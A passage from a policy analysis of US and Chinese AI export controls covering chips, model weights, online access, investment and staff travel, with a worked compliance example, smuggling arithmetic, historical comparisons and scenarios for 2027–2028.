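- a change that puts the technology's owner, or whoever controls it, outside China;
- any other case that the ministry specifies.

It also covers exports that had begun but were not complete. According to the last of the ministry's published answers, companies must decide for themselves whether the list covers their technology. Registration is less demanding than a licence, since the announcement requires information and does not mention approval. But a company that is unsure whether it must register has good reason to ask first and wait for an answer.

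The ministry says that most AI technology will remain free to export and that it will remove outdated items from the control list. Those removals matter because a fixed threshold of two trillion parameters would cover few models in 2026 but could cover many ordinary ones a few years later.

### Companies, money and staff

The rule on changes of ownership addresses a problem Beijing had just faced. The start-up behind Manus, an AI agent, had Chinese founders and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta announced that December that it would buy the company, reportedly for more than $2 billion. In January 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with its rules on exporting technology and investing abroad. In April, the state planning agency prohibited the purchase and told the companies to unwind it.

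China used its security review of foreign investment, although the seller was by then based in Singapore. Other founders can infer that moving their headquarters may not free a company from Chinese control if its technology and people came from China. The order is harder to enforce than an ordinary ban, because Meta's engineers could already have learned how the product worked. Beijing probably had the most leverage over people, and it reportedly stopped two of Manus's founders from leaving China during the review.

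Chinese law lets the authorities stop a citizen from leaving the country if they believe the trip could harm national security. In early 2025, officials reportedly advised leading AI entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The later travel curbs on AI staff at private firms seem to extend this practice. The government has not published a list of the people affected, so neither employees nor their foreign partners can be sure who may travel. Such advice can also affect people who face no formal ban.

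Chinese companies that invest abroad must file their plans with the planning agency and the commerce ministry, and sensitive projects need approval. This gives Beijing another way to stop a developer from moving to Singapore, because the founders usually need to set up a foreign company and transfer assets to it.

Since January 2025, a US Treasury rule has required Americans to report certain investments in Chinese AI developers and has prohibited others. Americans must report an investment in a developer that trains a model with more than 10^23 FLOP, and they may not invest in one that trains a model with more than 10^25. DeepSeek-V3's training compute falls between those thresholds, so if the rule were applied to that model alone, an American could have invested in DeepSeek but would have had to report it. Today's larger models are likely to exceed the higher threshold. In December 2025,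 Congress put these controls into law and ordered new regulations.

### One model under both systems

Suppose a developer in Beijing wants to train a model with 2.5 trillion parameters on rented chips in Malaysia and then publish the weights. The model has 50 billion active parameters and trains on 40 trillion tokens, so it needs:

6 × (50 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

At the speed per chip that DeepSeek achieved with V3, training it in three months would take about 4,700 H100s. Their combined total processing performance would be about 74 million, roughly six times the American limit.

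If a Malaysian company owns the data centre, its supplier now needs an American licence to ship any advanced chips there. If the chips are already there, the owner needs a licence before it starts to serve the Beijing developer above the limit. An existing contract can continue for now, but the owner must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027. An American-owned data centre would not need the licence for shipping chips to Malaysia, but its owner would still need the one for serving the developer.

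Without a licence, the developer could rent up to about 760 H100s. Training would then take around 18 months instead of three, and the model would probably be out of date by the time it was finished. Lower-precision arithmetic could shorten the training time, but the developer would still be far slower than a competitor with a full cluster.

The developer has to put its training software, and later the model as it trains, on machines in Malaysia. Under the reported thresholds, the model's 2.5 trillion parameters make it restricted, even though its training compute is only about an eighth of 10^26 FLOP. The ministry has promised nearly automatic licences for data centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad, but it did not mention rented ones. Renting a machine does not clearly transfer or license technology to the machine's owner, so the developer could argue that this step needs no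 licence, though a cautious company would ask the ministry.

Publishing a model's weights under an open licence lets people outside China use the technology, so the developer should probably register before publication while the temporary duty lasts. Once the proposal becomes final, the developer would need one of the nearly automatic licences. If the model's main skill were writing new malicious code, the developer might not be able to export it at all. American law would not stop people from downloading the model.

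**Selling the model.** The Chinese controls would not cover an API service run from China. The developer would need a licence to serve foreign customers from its own cloud in Singapore, but could get one quickly. It would need an ordinary licence to install a private copy for a Malaysian bank, at least until the weights were public and the bank could download them. American companies could also use the model, although federal agencies might refuse it.

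**Raising money.** At 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the model exceeds the Treasury's limit, so American funds could not buy a stake in the developer.

In this case, the American rule on rented chips has by far the largest effect. It could stop the model from being built or delay it by more than a year. The Chinese rules would mostly add paperwork and give the ministry advance notice. But the American rule depends on the data centre's owner finding out who its customer is. If the Beijing developer rented through a subsidiary of a subsidiary, the owner would have to trace the whole chain of ownership, as BIS now requires.

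### First effects

The chip controls have been in place for four years, and their clearest effects are shortages of compute among Chinese developers and more efficient designs. The newer rules are too recent for their effects to be clear. In early December, the November rule was little more than two weeks old, and existing data centres still had until February to apply, so a Chinese lab that rented chips in Malaysia in October could lawfully still have been using them in December.

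Beijing's registration requirement has had an effect sooner because it covers unfinished exports. The ministry cleared DeepSeek and MiniMax quickly, which suggests that it did not intend to stop ordinary business. But both are well-known companies whose models Beijing has reason to promote, and a small start-up might wait longer.

Z.ai and DeepSeek have also reportedly delayed releases. Delays are weak evidence about the controls, because developers also postpone releases when they lack chips, when a competitor has just launched something better or when tests find a fault, and they rarely give the reason. A dated application to the ministry, or a release soon after an approval, would be better evidence. If Chinese developers kept launching API services on schedule but published the weights weeks later, the controls would be a likely cause, since the proposal treats the two differently. The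 gap would have to be clearly longer than it was before the announcement, when Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights three days after giving subscribers access and Moonshot took 11 days with Kimi K3.

The June order had the most immediate effect of any of these controls, and it affected many Americans, whom the government had not meant to restrict. Foreign customers also learned that Washington could cut off access to a closed American model without notice.

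## Whether the controls are likely to last

The chip controls are the most likely of these measures to last. They mainly hurt Chinese developers, and Congress is close to writing a ban on the best chips into law. Limits on model weights and online access are less likely to last, because they make a country's own developers lose foreign customers.

### What lasting would mean

A control can remain in force after it stops working, so whether it is in force and whether it still works need separate tests. The end of 2028 is a useful date for these tests because the next American president takes office weeks later.

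| Control | It has lasted if, at the end of 2028 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chinese developers still cannot freely buy or rent the best American chips | Commerce requires licences; Congress may add a ban |
| Model weights | Developers need permission to publish their strongest weights, and officials sometimes refuse | Washington has no standing rule; Beijing proposes nearly automatic licences |
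| Online access | A government stops foreigners from using its country's best models | Washington's June order lasted under three weeks; Beijing's proposal exempts online services |
| Investment | Americans still cannot buy into leading Chinese developers, and Beijing still blocks foreign takeovers | Both restrictions apply, and the American one is in statute |
| Staff | Leading engineers still need official approval to travel or change country | China has unpublished travel curbs; the United States limits visas |

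A fixed chip limit also becomes stricter as chips improve. Nvidia's H200, which Commerce can license for China, has about 44% of the processing power of the B200, which is above the limit. If Nvidia's best chip in late 2028 were twice as powerful as the B200, the H200 would have only about 22% of that chip's power, so keeping the present rule until then would leave Chinese buyers further behind than they are now.

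### What keeps the controls in place

Fear of hacking drives controls in both Washington and Beijing. The House committees and Anthropic point to GLM-5.3's ability to attack software, and Anthropic's Mythos caused similar alarm in Beijing. The Straits Times reported in July 2026 that Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about new export limits and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology.

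Neither government has kept a control that badly hurt its own developers. Commerce withdrew the June order, and Beijing's October proposal was much milder than the July talks had suggested. Chip controls are easier to sustain because AI chips are scarce, so Nvidia can sell elsewhere much of what it cannot sell to China.

The two American parties also agree on chips. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, and Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, both support adding three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes their terms:

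- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or stock checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching controls.

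Negotiators included the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts in the defence bill they released on 8 December. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass them within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

Congress and the president agree less about the controls. In 2025, Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to remove the GAIN AI Act, a measure similar to the Overwatch Act, from the defence bill. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored both, now presents the Overwatch Act as support for President Trump's policy. But his announcement, in WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026), also shows that the act would limit the president's discretion. Before licensing weaker chips, Commerce would have to certify that the exports would not reduce American supply or give unauthorised users remote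 access. In 2025 the administration restricted Nvidia's H20 and then agreed to license it, all within four months, but reversing a ban in statute would take a vote in Congress.

Some companies gain from the controls and have reason to defend them. Anthropic, for example, has asked for tighter chip rules. In China, the controls have helped chip designers such as Cambricon, which the US government put on the Entity List in 2022. Cambricon's revenue in the first half of 2025 was about 44 times what it was a year earlier. Beijing has protected these designers' market by discouraging purchases of Nvidia's chips, and Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling the H200s that Washington licensed. Some separation in chips would therefore continue even if Washington lifted its controls.

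Retaliation can shorten the life of controls or prolong it. In September 2025, the Commerce Department extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. In October, Beijing announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that chipmakers and many other manufacturers need. After Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, each government suspended its new measure for a year. China's retaliation helped to get an American control suspended, but it also gave both governments a reason to accumulate restrictions to trade away later.

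### What wears them down

Nvidia has been the most powerful opponent of chip controls, but it has less at stake in China than it used to. By Faisal's account, it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there last quarter, about 4% of the $57 billion it earned from all customers in the same quarter a year earlier. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million fighting Banks's earlier bill and now said it supported the new one. ASML has more at stake, since it expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China. Lobbying in 2026 changed the terms of a control in the MATCH Act but did not stop it. An earlier draft banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, and negotiators softened it so that ASML would need permission.

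Users have had more success in protecting their access to Chinese models. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) describes two camps in Washington. One wants to restrict Chinese models or ban them from American infrastructure. The other, which includes many software engineers, warns about the cost. Huang said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that beat American ones on price, and the investor Bill Gurley called licensing open models contrary to free-market principles. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Coinbase and Shopify had deployed Chinese models by July. By December the federal government had removed DeepSeek from its own systems but left private companies free to use it.

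Trade diplomacy can delay enforcement even when it does not change the rules. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies, and American officials suspect it of diverting chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China and said he understood "both sides of it", according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

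Yet the November rule on rented chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the chip dispute unresolved. A consultant told Ng that progress was easier on farm trade than on AI and chips. Good relations between the two leaders may therefore slow new controls without removing old ones.

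Smuggling continues because it pays. Suppose a smuggler buys a server for c and can sell it in China for p, and officials seize a share s of shipments. Ignoring fines and prison, smuggling is profitable if:

(1 − s) × p > c, so s < 1 − c/p

If Chinese buyers pay 50% above the normal price, officials must seize at least a third of smuggled shipments to make smuggling unprofitable. If tighter controls push the price to double the normal one, officials must seize at least half. Location tracking could raise the share they catch, but the controls also raise the price smugglers can charge.

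Evasion weakens chip controls in practice, but it has usually led Washington to extend them. Nvidia's modified A800 and H800 chips led to the 2023 limits, and rented chips led to the November rule. Smuggling has had the same political effect. Scott opened the December hearing by saying that if advanced chips were going to China, the door "must be slammed shut". Huang conceded at the hearing that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

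A scandal also helped advance the latest measures. Huang resigned in November over his ties to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. He returned as chief executive within weeks. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the November rule the first policy response to the affair. Public anger may fade, but the House had passed a bill on remote access ten months earlier, so support for tighter rules does not depend on the scandal alone.

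Weights that are already public are beyond the reach of any new control, which can affect only the next model.

### How earlier controls ended or hardened

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep military and advanced civilian technology from the Soviet bloc. It eventually had 17 members, each with a veto over exceptions. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg evaded the controls by selling the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers, but CoCom survived, and the scandal led to stricter enforcement. CoCom closed in 1994 because the Soviet Union had collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, included Russia and gave no member a veto over another's exports.

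CoCom, the Cold War committee that coordinated Western export controls, lasted for decades, which suggests that chip controls can too if the rivalry does. It also relaxed its rules for China in the 1980s, when the United States saw China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, so a change in relations can matter more than a change in technology. The comparison is limited because few Western companies relied on Soviet computers, while Airbnb, DoorDash and many start-ups use Chinese models. The United States also has no comparable committee today. It relies on its power over foreign products made with American technology, and it presses the Netherlands and Japan to impose their own controls.

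**Encryption.** In the early 1990s, American law treated strong encryption software as a munition. Companies could generally export only weak versions with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher broke one in eight days with borrowed computers. By then, Phil Zimmermann's strong encryption program, PGP, had spread worldwide over the internet, and foreign companies were selling products that American companies could not export. A federal appeals court panel ruled in 1999 that encryption source code was protected speech, though the court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. In January 2000 the government let companies export consumer products with strong encryption after a single review.

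Export controls on encryption are the closest match for controls on model weights. Encryption software and model weights are both files that anyone can copy, foreign developers offer alternatives, and a ban on publishing weights could raise the same free-speech question. The comparison is poor for chips, because an ordinary computer could run PGP, while training a leading model takes thousands of processors that few companies can make. Officials also came to accept that strong encryption made online commerce safer. They are less likely to see the spread of a model that can hack that way, even though defenders can use it too.

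**Huawei.** Congress, suspicious of Huawei's network equipment, barred federal agencies from buying it in 2018 and later paid small telephone companies to replace it. Other suppliers, mainly Ericsson and Nokia, could take Huawei's place. American chip rules also spread the ban abroad. Britain decided in January 2020 to allow Huawei a limited role in its 5G networks, but reversed the decision in July, after new American rules threatened Huawei's chip supply.

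Replacement suppliers and public money helped make the ban on network equipment permanent. A ban on Chinese models would lack good enough replacements while American open models lag behind. The security case also differs, because network equipment needs updates and maintenance from its maker, while a company can run downloaded weights without contact with the developer.

A control on a single company is also easier to bargain away. In April 2018 the Commerce Department cut off Huawei's smaller competitor, ZTE, from American parts. Trump intervened at Xi's request, and by July ZTE was buying them again in return for a $1 billion fine and new management. Any sanctions on Moonshot or Alibaba could be lifted in a similar deal.

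### What other countries choose

Few governments outside the United States and China have sided completely with either. Many buy American chips, use models from both countries and fund some local development.

The Gulf states come closest to choosing a side on hardware. G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, sold its Chinese holdings before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved the sale of Nvidia's best chips to G42 and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, with a limit of 35,000 chips each. Abu Dhabi is less strict about models. Its AI university built K2 Think, a reasoning model released in September 2025, on Alibaba's Qwen.

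The European Union depends on American chips and cloud companies but wants its own capacity. In 2025 it announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres. France's Mistral develops open models. Italy blocked DeepSeek's app over privacy in January 2025, but Europeans could still run DeepSeek's model weights.

The Netherlands may also be slower to match American controls under the MATCH Act because of its recent dispute with China over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order taking control of decisions at the company. Beijing then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers ran short of simple chips, and the Dutch suspended the order in November.

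India treats Chinese apps and Chinese models differently. It banned TikTok in 2020, but in January 2025 its technology minister said India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers. The government also rents out subsidised chips, mostly American designs, and has chosen local companies such as Sarvam to build Indian models. Its programme costs about $1.25 billion over five years, which is enough to build models that handle Indian languages but not to fund a frontier lab.

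Southeast Asia has the most to lose from being forced to choose between American and Chinese technology, because its data centres serve customers from both countries. Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips in July 2025, after pressure from Washington. It is now building two national AI systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese, according to a headline published with Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). In 2025, Singapore's national AI programme released a version of its regional language model built on Qwen, a Chinese model, after previously using American base models.

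These choices limit what either government can achieve. Washington has leverage because nobody else can supply comparable chips in large numbers, but it would lose some of that leverage if Huawei could export good AI chips in volume. Washington could demand that buyers give up Chinese models in return for American chips, but that condition would probably meet more opposition than the AI Diffusion Rule, which met too much to survive.

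### Separation, openness or selective control

Fuller separation would mean that Chinese models leave the American market, Chinese users lose most of their remaining access to American technology, and other countries have to choose between the two. Signs of movement in this direction include the defence bill, the Manus decision, China's travel curbs, and Bessent's threat in July 2026 to sanction Chinese labs that had built their models on "theft".

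But this outcome needs several controls to tighten together. Suppose the controls on chips, weights, online access, investment and staff each have a 60% chance of tightening by the end of 2028, independently of one another. The chance that all five do is:

0.6^5 ≈ 8%

A crisis over Taiwan, or a major cyberattack traced to a Chinese model, could tighten all five at once. If such a crisis has a 15% chance, the total becomes:

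0.15 + 0.85 × 0.08 ≈ 22%

The inputs are guesses, but a single shock clearly matters more here than the gradual growth of separate rules.

A return to openness, in which Chinese companies could buy or rent the best American chips with routine permission and companies and staff could again move freely, probably has about a one-in-ten chance. The H20 and H200 decisions and the abandoned Diffusion Rule show that Washington sometimes retreats, and the savings for users and sales for Nvidia are reasons to retreat further. However, the ban on the best chips survived the friendliest year of Trump's dealings with Xi, and Beijing now has its own reasons to keep Nvidia out. The Republicans' losses in November's midterm elections are unlikely to help, since Warren backs all three chip bills. She complains in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix,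 2026) that the government let Nvidia put national security at risk.

The most likely outcome is selective control, in which online services cross many borders but the best chips, the strongest weights and some staff do not. China's October proposal already separates online use from transfers of technology. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) concludes that Beijing is more interested in controlling how its AI leaves the country than in keeping it at home. The American arrangement is similar, since the leading closed models are sold in most countries but not in China.

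The controls do not yet stop the strongest Chinese weights from leaving the country. Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July, and China's proposal would make licences for open releases nearly automatic. Developers could still stop releasing such weights for commercial reasons, without the government refusing a licence. Alibaba already keeps some of its largest models closed, and Moonshot has begun charging large resellers. If releases stopped, it would be hard to tell whether the controls or a change in business plans was responsible. A clearer sign of state control would be a developer that offered a model online but failed to get a licence to publish its weights.

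Published forecasts cover narrower questions, such as Bloomberg's about the defence bill and Ahmed's that the Chinese lag could reach nine months. Several dates should provide better evidence:

| Date | Event | Points towards separation | Points towards openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Final votes on the defence bill | All three chip bills become law | The bills fail or lose their main provisions |
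| December 2026 | Trump and Xi meet at the G20 summit in Miami | New sanctions or a cancelled meeting | Trump offers better chips in a trade deal |
| 10 January 2027 | The trade truce expires | Both governments revive suspended controls | They renew it and drop some technology controls |
| 17 February 2027 | Licence deadline for data centres that serve Chinese companies | Commerce refuses most applications | Commerce approves most or extends the deadline |
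| Around May 2027 | Allies' 150 days under the MATCH Act end, if it passes in December | The Netherlands and Japan match the controls | They refuse, and Washington grants exemptions |
| Around June 2028 | The 18-month chip ban could lapse, if it starts in December | Congress extends it | It expires without a replacement |
| No date set | China issues its final export list | Open releases need case-by-case approval | Officials drop large models from the list |

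Trump's personal role makes the early dates hard to predict. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Trump telephoned Huang twice during Huang's absence from Nvidia. The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear on 17 December. If Lutnick testifies that the White House delayed action against Megaspeed to protect relations with Beijing, Congress will have more reason to take such decisions away from the president.
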